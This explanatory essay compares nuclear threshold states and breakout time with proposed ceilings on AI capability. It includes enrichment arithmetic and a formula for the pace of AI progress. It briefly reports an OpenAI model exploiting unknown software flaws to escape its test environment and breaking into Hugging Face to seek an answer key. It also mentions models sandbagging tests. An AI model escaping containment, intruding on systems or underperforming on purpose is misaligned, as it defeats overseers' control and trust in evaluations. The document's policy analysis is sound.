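# Latent capability and breakout time under a ceiling on AI: what nuclear threshold states suggest

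## Threshold states and a ceiling on AI capability

A nuclear threshold state is a country that has no nuclear weapons but could build one quickly if its government chose to. Japan, the usual example, enriches uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium but has never made a bomb. Analysts use the term latent capability for the materials, equipment and know-how that would let such a country build a weapon. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because some proposals would have governments stop AI development at about the level of the best human experts until researchers work out how to make stronger systems safe. Every government and company at that limit would already have most of what it needed to build stronger systems.

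### How a lawful state gets close to a bomb

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, whose atoms split when they absorb a neutron and release more neutrons, sustaining a chain reaction. In practice that means uranium-235 or plutonium-239, both of which are hard to get. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate the two by weight. To raise the share of uranium-235, a process called enrichment, modern plants turn the uranium into a gas, spin it very fast in centrifuges and draw off the part near the centre, which holds a little more uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them together. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers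 want about 90%.

In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium chemically. The chemistry is old, but used fuel is so radioactive that workers have to do the reprocessing by remote control, behind thick shielding.

Producing the uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of building a simple bomb. The United States spent most of the Manhattan Project's budget on plants to produce these materials, and the project's designers trusted the simpler uranium bomb enough that it was dropped on Hiroshima without a test explosion. A state that can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel has therefore overcome the main obstacle, and it may have done so for ordinary reasons. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel will also make bomb material if the operators rearrange them or feed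 the gas through again.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, leaves that overlap in place. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their arsenals and undertook to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they kept an "inalienable right" under Article IV to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Some governments, including the United States, have disputed that this right covers enrichment and reprocessing. But the treaty neither mentions nor forbids either activity, and Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil and Japan all enrich uranium as members. A member may also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests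 at risk. So a state can acquire centrifuges, enriched uranium and trained staff under inspection, without breaking any rule, and end up close to having a weapon.

A threshold state could cross the threshold in two ways. In a breakout, the government openly abandons or breaches the limit at sites the inspectors already know. In a sneak-out, it tries to do so secretly at sites it never declared. Breakout time is the time from the decision to cross until the state reaches the threshold. Other governments care about it because it is the most time they could have to notice and respond. An agreement can lengthen it without removing the state's know-how, as the 2015 deal with Iran tried to do.

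### Why stop AI at human level

A company trains an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file that the company can copy and run as often as its chips allow. Nobody can write a particular goal into that file by hand, which is central to the case for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue what its makers intend. Alignment failures in today's models are mostly survivable, but they might not be in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost everything.

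A ceiling is an agreed or imposed upper limit on how capable an AI system may be, and the superhuman threshold is the level the ceiling is meant to keep anyone from reaching. The most detailed proposal for a ceiling is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. It tells a year-by-year story of a course of action called Plan A. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict it. Its members put the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

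*Executive summary*, hardlyworking1's unofficial digest of the scenario, describes a deal that the United States reaches with China in 2029, after AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and all new training runs stop for a while. In the early 2030s training resumes inside data centres that both sides audit, under a ceiling that the two governments raise at the same rate. Companies publish their methods but keep their weights closed. Around 2035 everyone pauses at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches the leading human experts in every field. The pause lasts until 2040, when the AIs and their overseers start working towards superintelligence, ten years after it would otherwise have arrived in the scenario. To discourage anyone from breaking the deal, each country builds its new data centres where the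 other could destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says the 2040 restart date was chosen for narrative flow and the wait could last until 2100 if the AIs advised it. Kokotajlo likewise says the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Plans for a ceiling should probably allow for decades as well as the five years in the story.

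The case for a ceiling at human level, rather than lower, is that such AIs might be both controllable and useful for alignment research. In Alexander's account, they would still resemble current AIs, so the alignment methods that more or less work now might more or less work then. If those methods failed, safeguards could still contain the systems: data centres with connections so narrow that copying out the weights would take decades, AIs from rival companies monitoring each other, and humans reviewing anything suspicious. Nobody expects these safeguards to contain a superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy human-level AIs working at a hundred times human speed plausibly could in a few years.

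There is already evidence against the containment half of this. In July 2026, as Kokotajlo discusses in the same interview, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to get out of its test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. The episode suggests that the guards would have to be very good well before the AIs reached the ceiling. It does not refute Plan A, because the test environment was nothing like the plan's fortified sites.

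Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop earlier, before AI can do AI research, because they worry that AI with that ability could set off rapid gains that nobody controls. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, objects instead that people working on alignment with AI help are likely to settle on wrong answers and press ahead anyway (quoted in thezvi 2026, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). The disagreement is partly about how long a deal would last. The AI Futures Project's members say that a full stop is the better choice if the deal is stable and more capable AIs add little to safety (quoted in hardlyworking1). They suspect the deal would collapse within a decade or so, and would rather use the time before then.

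Where to stop is the choice that matters most for the nuclear comparison. Stopping at TED-AI provides an enormous research workforce but puts every participant right next to the threshold, much as a treaty that permits enrichment does. Stopping lower gives up useful work but keeps participants further from the threshold.

### Three ways to state the limit

Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment from a sample, but no instrument can measure AI capability in the same way. Proposals for a ceiling on AI capability address this problem in different ways.

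One option is to set the ceiling on measured capability, as Plan A does. An AI may match the top human experts on a battery of tasks but not exceed them. This directly limits capability, which is what people worry about, but it relies heavily on the tests. A developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, so a model above the ceiling would already exist by the time anyone discovered it. Testers can also miss abilities that better instructions or extra software tools would bring out, and a model that recognised the test might underperform on purpose.

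A cap on training compute avoids the testing problem by limiting the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which auditors can count, and they can refuse a run before it starts. Scher and colleagues propose such a cap, backed by restrictions on research. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As they concede, nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and better methods keep getting more capability from the same number of operations.

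Governments could also freeze AI at its current level. Companies would keep running their existing models, but nobody would train a stronger one. This needs no agreement on what "human level" means, which is an advantage in negotiations between rivals. Plan A opens with a temporary freeze, and the AI Futures Project also sketches a long one called Plan S, for shutting it all down. But only a handful of companies have frontier models. A strict freeze would lock in their lead, and a freeze that let others catch up would end with many more actors at the limit than when it began.

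As of early October 2026, no ceiling in any of these forms binds any government or company. Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but not on any limit that either could verify. The European Union's AI Act includes a compute threshold, but regulators use it to decide which developers owe extra safety duties, and developers may train past it. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

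### Matching the parts

AI chips play the role that centrifuges play in a nuclear programme. Both are scarce, come from few suppliers, and serve civil and dangerous ends equally well. A data centre can answer customers' questions one month and train a forbidden model the next. Alexander notes that only a few firms design AI chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few make them, including TSMC, Intel and SMIC. Because of this concentration, Plan A's designers think the two governments could track nearly all the world's AI chips.

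Model weights are like a stock of enriched uranium. They store past effort, so whoever holds the weights of an AI at the ceiling starts close to the threshold, just as a state with highly enriched uranium starts close to a bomb. The AI Futures Project recommends against releasing frontier weights partly because a secret project that obtained them might quickly cover the remaining distance. But uranium has mass and runs out with use, whereas a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place.

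The nuclear analogy is weakest between AI researchers and weapons scientists. Weapons scientists keep their designs secret, but under Plan A companies would publish their algorithms, including ones that regulators then ban from use, so a good part of the know-how for crossing the ceiling would be public. Unlike enriched uranium, the AIs at the ceiling are also researchers, so they could help with the work of crossing it.

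The nuclear terms "breakout" and "sneakout" both apply to AI. A government would be breaking out if it expelled the auditors and used its licensed data centres to train a superhuman model, and sneaking out if it trained the model on hidden chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, describes a hybrid in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The defector tampers with the monitoring equipment and trains in secret inside a declared data centre, so that the other parties see normal activity there.

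Plan A also has something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain. Countries outside the original deal accept the rules and in return receive data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. But Plan A has no counterpart to the five nuclear powers. When the treaty began, some states already had nuclear weapons and could threaten any state that tried to build them. Under a ceiling, no state has AI above the limit, so the United States and China are threshold states like the rest.

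Companies can be threshold actors too. Governments keep close control of the companies that enrich uranium. The British and Dutch states each own a third of Urenco, the best-known enricher in Western Europe, and no such company has set out to build a bomb on its own account. In AI, the firms themselves hold the weights, employ the researchers and run most of the chips, and several of them openly say that superintelligence is their goal. To avoid a monopoly, Plan A would deliberately let many companies in many countries reach the level of the pause, with each government regulating its own firms while the others verify. Davidson warns that through the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would then collect the computing power and software for a very fast run at superintelligence. A ceiling therefore has to restrain companies as well as states, and a company could start to cross it before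 its own government had decided anything.

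## How nuclear breakout time is calculated

For a state that enriches uranium, breakout time is the work needed to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium divided by the work its centrifuges can do in a year. By convention, these estimates end when the uranium is ready, so they exclude the time needed to build the weapon.

### One bomb's worth

Most estimates use the IAEA's "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary sets at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more). At the 90% enrichment that weapon designers want, 27.8 kg of uranium contains that much uranium-235.

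The glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This quantity allows for losses in manufacture and differs from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. George Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that it is not the minimum for a bomb either. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg and the IAEA uses 8 kg, because they make different assumptions about the adversary. Moore adds that halving the IAEA's plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is chronically short of money. So the 25 kg in the uranium calculation is partly an administrative convention, and a designer who needed only half as much would need roughly half the time.

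### Measuring the work

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called feed, and splits it into a richer product and a poorer waste stream. No uranium disappears along the way, and no uranium-235 does either, which fixes the amounts. Let P be the mass of product, F the feed and T the waste, and let p, f and t be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Then:

F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)

T = F − P

The effort depends on how far the plant moves the material from its starting mixture. Physicists measure it with a value function, which gives each kilogram of uranium a number according to its uranium-235 fraction x:

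V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. Its odd shape has a practical purpose. With this formula, a centrifuge adds about the same value in a year whatever mixture it is working on, so one number can describe the capacity of a whole plant. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

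Work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

The result is in separative work units (SWU). If a plant starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and leaves waste at 0.3%, making 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% takes 6,062 kg of feed and leaves 6,035 kg of waste. The value function gives about 1.76 per kilogram for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying these by the masses gives 49 for the product, 34,828 for the waste and 29,517 for the feed. Adding the product and waste figures and subtracting the feed figure gives about 5,360 SWU.

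To turn that into time, divide by what the centrifuges can do. Iran's first-generation machine, the IR-1, manages about one SWU a year, the figure that Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* judged reasonable after a record of uneven performance. The 2015 agreement left Iran 5,060 of them for enrichment, or about 5,060 SWU a year. The same calculation from three starting points gives:

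| Starting material | Feed needed | Work remaining | Share of work already done | Time at 5,060 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | none | 12.7 months |
| Reactor-grade uranium (3.67%) | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 64% | 4.5 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (60%) | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 98% | 9 days |

Most of the work comes early because it consists mainly of removing uranium-238, and most of the uranium-238 is removed at low enrichment. There is one kilogram of uranium-235 in about 140 kg of natural uranium, in 27 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, and in less than 2 kg enriched to 60%. The enrichment percentage is therefore a poor measure of how much work remains. Uranium at 3.67% is nearly as far from 90% as natural uranium is, but almost two-thirds of the work of reaching 90% is done. At 20%, the top of the range the IAEA classes as low-enriched,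 about 90% of the work is done.

Breakout time also depends on how much U-235 is left in the waste. Matthew Sharp's *Coming Up Short* (2026), a set of deliberately simple breakout calculations, assumes that Iran leaves 1.5% U-235 in the waste when it enriches from 3.67% to 90%. Each kilogram of product then takes about 40 SWU instead of the 69 in the example above, but it uses 40 kg of feed instead of 27. A state with plenty of enriched uranium can therefore finish sooner by leaving more U-235 in the waste, and limiting its stock prevents it from doing so.

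A cap on enrichment thus gives much less breakout time when it is close to the forbidden level. If Iran had kept to 60%, the cap would have left 2% of the work undone. For a ceiling on AI, the equivalent question is how much of the work of reaching superhuman AI would remain for a developer at the ceiling. AI has no unit like the SWU to measure this.

### Working backwards from a year

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The negotiators used this calculation in reverse, starting with a target breakout time and working back to limits on Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges. Iran's breakout time was a matter of weeks when the talks began, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), and the American negotiators had instructions to extend it to a year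 and keep it there for at least a decade. They could allow a larger uranium stock in exchange for fewer centrifuges, or the reverse.

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) itself set the main limits:

- For ten years, Iran would enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1s, all at the Natanz plant, and store its surplus machines under IAEA monitoring.
- For fifteen years, it would enrich to no more than 3.67% and do no enrichment at Fordow, its other plant.
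- For fifteen years, it would hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, at that level.
- For ten years, its research with uranium would cover only four advanced centrifuge models and would accumulate no enriched uranium. Tests of up to 30 IR-6 and IR-8 machines would wait for eight and a half years.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and its low-enriched uranium stock by about 97%, from around 10,000 kg. It also closed the plutonium route by requiring Iran to rebuild its Arak reactor to a safer design and to do no reprocessing for fifteen years.

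The limits put breakout time at close to a year. The 300 kg of gas contained about 203 kg of uranium, a little over a quarter of the 740 kg of 3.67% feed needed for a bomb. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, bringing the total work to about 4,400 SWU, or ten and a half months for 5,060 IR-1s. Operators would also have needed time to reconnect the centrifuges, which they had arranged to make reactor fuel.

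Without any one of the limits, breakout would have taken less than ten and a half months. With three times as many IR-1s, Iran would have needed three and a half months. With 740 kg of 3.67% uranium in store, it would have needed four and a half months using the permitted machines. If Iran could have held its 300 kg of gas at 20%, it would have had more than enough feed for a bomb and needed about five more weeks of enrichment. With 5,060 IR-6s, at roughly six SWU a year each, it would have needed under two months. The research limits were meant to delay Iran's mastery of centrifuges like the IR-6, because a state that has mastered a better centrifuge can install it after it breaks out.

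Sharp's calculation allows for new machines. He starts Iran with the permitted stock and about 5,000 SWU of capacity, then adds two cascades, or linked groups, of about 170 IR-1s each month. Iran needs seven months to build up 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium, enough to make 25 kg of product at his wasteful setting, and just under two more to enrich it to 90%. With time added for the reconnection, his total is nearly a year. His model and the simple division differ over waste, new machines and the amount of product, so they agree only roughly, but both support the official figure.

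CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* puts the end of the one-year breakout time at about 2026, when the centrifuge limits would have begun to lapse. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated that breakout time would fall to about ten weeks in the deal's thirteenth year and to less than three weeks in its sixteenth, even if Iran complied fully. The negotiators had secured a year's warning for a decade, expecting trust or a later agreement to replace it.

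### From a year to under a week

Before an interim deal in November 2013, Iran's breakout time was about two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for a bomb once enriched further. The interim deal required Iran to dilute or convert that gas, and the JCPOA lengthened breakout time further. The Obama administration estimated the new breakout time at about twelve months, and the US Director of National Intelligence gave a similar assessment in January 2019.

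By then the United States had already left the deal. President Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal for another year, and inspectors kept checking its compliance. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran dropped its commitments one at a time from 8 May 2019 and stopped observing the rest on 23 February 2021.

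In June 2020 Iran was enriching uranium to 4.5%, barely above the limit, but it held 1,088 kg of enriched uranium and was running more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones. Estimates of its breakout time ranged from three to six months. The Arms Control Association attributes this range to uncertainty about how well the advanced centrifuges performed. By contrast, analysts had a decade of inspectors' data on the IR-1, and the United States reportedly ran its own cascade to test its assumptions.

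Iran began producing 60% uranium at Natanz in April 2021 and at Fordow in November 2022. In March 2022, a State Department official estimated that Iran could produce enough uranium for one bomb in as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

A change at Fordow in December 2024 shows how much of the enrichment work is done at low concentrations. Operators had been feeding 5% enriched uranium into two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges to make 60% uranium, and they switched the feed to 20%. The plant's output of 60% uranium rose to more than 34 kg a month, close to the 42 kg needed for a bomb. By 17 May 2025 the IAEA estimated Iran's stock of 60% uranium at 408.6 kg, about 50% more than in February. That would be enough for nearly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further with little waste.

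The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in the same month that Iran would "probably" need less than a week for the first. The formula gives a similar result. Fordow then had about 1,220 IR-6s enriching uranium. At six SWU a year each, they could do 20 SWU a day and complete the remaining 126 SWU in just over six days, not counting the time to reconnect them. The same machines would need about two months to enrich the entire stock.

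Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and the IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began. Even before that, the inspectors could no longer supply all the figures the calculation needs. Iran had barred them from centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and removed their surveillance equipment in June 2022. By 2025 the IAEA had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made. It could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but it didn't know how many centrifuges Iran might quickly install.

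Iran also kept what it had learned. *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?*, which Sharp and Nate Swanson wrote for Foreign Affairs in May 2026, estimates that Iran's best centrifuges were about six times as efficient by June 2025 as its best in 2015. Sharp calculates that with the JCPOA's stock of enriched uranium and 5,000 IR-1s, breakout would take four to five months instead of nearly a year if Iran also added six cascades of advanced machines a month, the pace inspectors saw in 2025. If Iran started with no centrifuges or enriched uranium and installed machines at that pace, breakout would still take only six or seven months. Sharp warns that this assumes Iran has the machines ready to install, which nobody outside Iran can check.

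Analysts had predicted part of this when the Biden administration tried to revive the deal. The Quincy Institute expected a revived deal to give a breakout time of six to nine months, instead of the original twelve. Opponents used the shorter time to argue against a revival. According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), they mainly argued that a deal could ship out uranium and dismantle centrifuges but could not undo the experience Iran had gained. They were right about that, but a deal would still have had value, because several months is much longer than the week or less that Iran needed without one.

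### What the number leaves out

After producing the uranium, Iran would still have to convert the gas to metal, shape a core, surround it with explosives and, for a usable weapon, fit the device into a missile. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) allowed six to eighteen months for this. Former American officials have suggested about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 put the total at two years. In March 2025, according to Defense Priorities' *Why Iran talks should deal only with nuclear issues* (2026), American intelligence found that Iran had no weaponisation programme and would need at least a year to be able to build a bomb. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of "less than one week" two months later is consistent with that finding, because it covered only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

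The IAEA's planning figures for turning material into finished metal parts are much shorter, at one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium and seven to ten days for metal. But the agency assumes that the state has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts. A government could do most of that beforehand in small buildings that are hard to find, so the months of weapon work may come before the breakout instead of after it. Negotiators therefore have good reason to concentrate on uranium enrichment, which takes large plants and leaves traces.

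The Arms Control Association and Crisis Group both argue that estimates for a single bomb also exaggerate the danger. Iran had never tested a weapon, and if it tested its first, it would have none left. Crisis Group estimated that producing enough material for two bombs would take twice as long, and enough for a small arsenal several times as long. The objection was strong in 2015, when the nuclear deal was about to leave Iran with less than one bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium feed. It was much weaker by May 2025, when Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for nearly ten bombs.

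Breakout estimates also leave out sneak-outs, in which a state uses only secret sites, so a long breakout time at the known plants is little reassurance if there is another plant elsewhere. Defense One notes that a sneak-out would take much longer because it could not draw on the declared stock and machines. But it might go unseen for longer. Crisis Group reported that American intelligence expected Iran to choose that route if it ever decided to build a bomb, and noted that Iran had built both Natanz and Fordow in secret.

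### Was a year the right target?

Some critics thought a one-year breakout time was too short. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* questioned whether, within a year, inspectors could detect a violation and governments could agree on a response. Endtime's *Former Top US Officials Say One-Year Not Enough Time to Stop Iran* reported that former CIA director Michael Hayden, former IAEA safeguards chief Olli Heinonen and former State Department official Ray Takeyh had made a similar case in the Washington Post.

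Crisis Group argued almost the reverse. Inspectors would quickly notice anything as brazen as making weapons-grade uranium at monitored sites, it said, and American aircraft in the Gulf could strike within days, so there was little practical difference between breakout times of six, twelve and twenty-four months. The two sides had different responses in mind. Air strikes need days of warning, but sanctions and diplomacy need many months to change a government's mind, and a coalition may need months to agree that a violation has happened.

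Crisis Group's argument also assumed that inspectors were closely watching the known plants, but in February 2021 Iran ended the daily access that the JCPOA had given them. Once breakout time had fallen to about a week, Iran could in principle have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb between two visits. To be safe, breakout time must therefore be longer than the gap between inspections plus the time governments need to decide and act.

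Another objection is that breakout time measures ability but not intent. Crisis Group pointed out that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for the four years before 2015, yet Iran had not tried to break out. The Arms Control Association made the same point about 2019 and 2020, when Iran notified the IAEA of each breach and used its shrinking breakout time to press for sanctions relief. Both organisations wanted limits on the programme, but thought the limits would last only if outside powers also addressed the threats that might make Iran want a bomb.

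The focus on a single number also affected the bargaining. According to Council for a Livable World, American opponents of a deal used breakout time to demand so few centrifuges that Iran would refuse, while Iranian hardliners demanded more than any American could accept. It also noted that North Korea was the only country to have built a bomb through breakout. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security*, an academic study, treats breakout time as a product of the negotiations.

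Even so, a target that could be calculated gave negotiators a common scale for centrifuges, uranium and research, which a general promise of restraint could not. They could trade one against another and estimate how much each concession would reduce the warning time. The weakness was that the calculation assumed Iran's skills would stay roughly the same. Once Iran could build and install better centrifuges faster, the same limits no longer provided a year of warning.

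## How long the last step to superhuman AI would take

For AI, breakout time is the distance between the ceiling and the superhuman threshold, divided by the speed at which a developer could cover it. The distance is hard to measure because AI has no equivalent of the separative work unit. The speed also changes along the way, because better AI speeds up the remaining research.

### Distance and speed

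A developer starts from the best system it has when it decides to build superhuman AI. If the ceiling works, that system will be at the ceiling. A developer that had secretly kept better training methods or a stronger model would start closer to superhuman AI than the auditors believed.

The distance also depends on where the threshold lies. Plan A sets it at a different level than Scher and colleagues do, and someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics might set it lower than either. A company could be years from one of these thresholds and months from another with the same chips.

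How long the last step would take depends on chips, methods, staff and the AI systems that help with the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Auditors who watched only for large training runs would therefore miss most of the computing behind a breakout. Better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. A common estimate is a threefold reduction each year, but others range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Leading AI companies doubled or tripled their headcount each year from 2023 to 2025.

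The AIs that Plan A would permit for alignment research could also write training code, design experiments and look for better methods of building a stronger model. Nuclear programs have no counterpart to these systems. A government that broke out could give its AIs this work and would not have to recruit anyone. The AIs' makers might train them to refuse, but whoever holds the weights can retrain them.

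### A formula for the speed

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper on how long an AI pause could last, combines these parts in one formula. He measures capability on a scale, F, that runs from 0 to 1. Zero is the Automated Coder, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and 1 is TED-AI. The speed of progress is:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is the developer's total computing power and x is the share it spends on capability research. The exponent of 0.5, the research elasticity, means that a developer needs four times the research compute to make progress twice as fast. φ(F) is research productivity, or how much progress a given amount of compute yields when the developer's AIs are at level F. Gan assumes that φ(F) rises tenfold between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, that half of the compute goes to research, and that total compute doubles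 every six months.

He then sets the starting pace so that covering the whole scale takes 18 months at full speed. The developer covers about 1.2% of the scale a month at first and about 35% a month by the end. Better AIs multiply the pace by ten and extra chips by 2.8. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

These numbers are scenario inputs, not estimates. The 18 months comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments, and Gan assumes the elasticity, the tenfold gain and the growth in chips. In his slower case of 36 months, his formula still gives only about four months for the second half of the scale. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for going from Automated Coder to TED-AI have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, so the forecasters allow for a crossing many times slower than the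 one in Gan's main example.

The formula also gives the time to TED-AI from a ceiling partway up the scale. The table below applies it to a developer that starts from every ceiling with the chips it had at the Automated Coder and again uses half of them for research. In one column, the developer keeps doubling its chips every six months after the breakout, and in the other, foreign suppliers stop supplying it with chips on the first day. Effort here means research capacity (the square root of research compute) multiplied by time, much as separative work counts centrifuges multiplied by time.

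| Ceiling on Gan's scale | Share of effort already done | Time to TED-AI, chips growing | Time to TED-AI, chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Automated Coder) | none | 18 months | 32 months |
| One quarter | 49% | 11.5 months | 16 months |
| One half | 76% | 6.3 months | 7.6 months |
| Three quarters | 91% | 2.5 months | 2.7 months |

From halfway, a breakout takes 6.3 months here but only 3 on Gan's full-speed path, because on that path the developer has already spent 15 months adding chips by then. Cutting off the supply of chips adds 14 months to a breakout from the bottom of the scale but only about a week to one from three quarters of the way up, because the developer would finish before the missing chips made much difference.

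Gan's scale stops at TED-AI, the level at which Plan A would pause, so his formula doesn't directly cover a breakout from that ceiling to superintelligence. If progress continued at the pace it reaches at the end of his scale, without accelerating further, a developer would cover the same distance again in under three months. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is closer than that or much further away, but the calculation suggests that a pause at TED-AI would have to rely more on tight control of chips and quick detection than on the distance left to superintelligence.

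### Choosing the breakout time first

Under a proposal that appeared online in September 2026, shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping, governments would first choose a breakout time, as the JCPOA negotiators did, and then set a capability ceiling and a chip limit to produce it. The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years. The threshold would be an AI that can improve itself without human help, or one that could help someone carry out a biological attack.

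The author thinks governments need about a year to notice a breakout and react, but would aim for three years to leave a margin for error. If the actual time turned out to be a third of the target, governments would then still have a year instead of four months. The author believed that, at the pace of September 2026, AI was only one to two years from improving itself without people. A freeze at that level would miss the target, so the author would have OpenAI destroy the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic destroy those of Mythos and Fable 5.1.

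Deleting weights would lengthen breakout time, as the JCPOA's cut in Iran's uranium stock did, but only by a limited amount. Anyone can download open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies. The author puts these models six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Adding that lag to the author's one to two years gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, so deletion alone would reach the two-year minimum only in the upper part of that range. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the companies would remember how they had built the deleted models and could skip the experiments that failed. Auditors would also have to verify that no copy had survived, which is harder than checking whether a cylinder of uranium has left the country.

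Chip limits would have to provide the rest of the breakout time. The author suggests that a ceiling at GPT-6 might give about the same breakout time as a ceiling at a weaker model with twice the chips. The JCPOA negotiators made a similar trade between uranium and centrifuges. In Gan's formula, large chip cuts add relatively little time. If the number of chips stays fixed after the breakout, doubling the time to TED-AI means cutting research compute to a quarter. With a ceiling at the Automated Coder, ending the growth in chips would be enough for a two-year breakout time, and removing about a quarter of the existing chips would give three years. With a ceiling halfway up the scale, a two-year breakout time would leave the developer with a tenth of its chips, and a three-year one with less than a twentieth. AI companies would accept the lower ceiling much more easily than chip cuts that deep,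 if they could keep serving customers.

The author would also let the limits change. If someone leaked a method that made training more efficient, the authority running the pause could order companies to delete the strongest permitted model. If someone released a model above the ceiling, the authority could cut everyone's chip allowance. This would keep the breakout time roughly constant, which the JCPOA's fixed limits failed to do once Iran had better centrifuges. But companies would lose products because of something someone else did, and governments would have to agree on how much a leaked method improved training efficiency.

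Another option is to restrict what developers may do with their AIs. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a small version of this. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that alignment and security work are exempt, that Anthropic itself decides what counts as such work, and that nobody outside the company is monitoring it. Such a rule also does little to lengthen breakout time, because a developer that has obeyed it until then can ignore it as soon as it decides to, whereas a developer without chips or weights has to replace them first.

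### Uranium also speeds up near the end

The proposal sets a wide margin partly because its author argues that each advance in AI makes the next one quicker. Uranium enrichment differs, the author argues, because every unit takes the same work to make, so having half of what a bomb needs does not speed up the other half.

This is right about quantity, since a second bomb's worth of uranium takes as long as the first, but wrong about the level of enrichment, which is the closer parallel to a ceiling on capability. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early, as in Gan's model, where a developer halfway up the scale has done 76% of the effort. Uranium is, if anything, more extreme, with only 2% of the work left at 60% enrichment.

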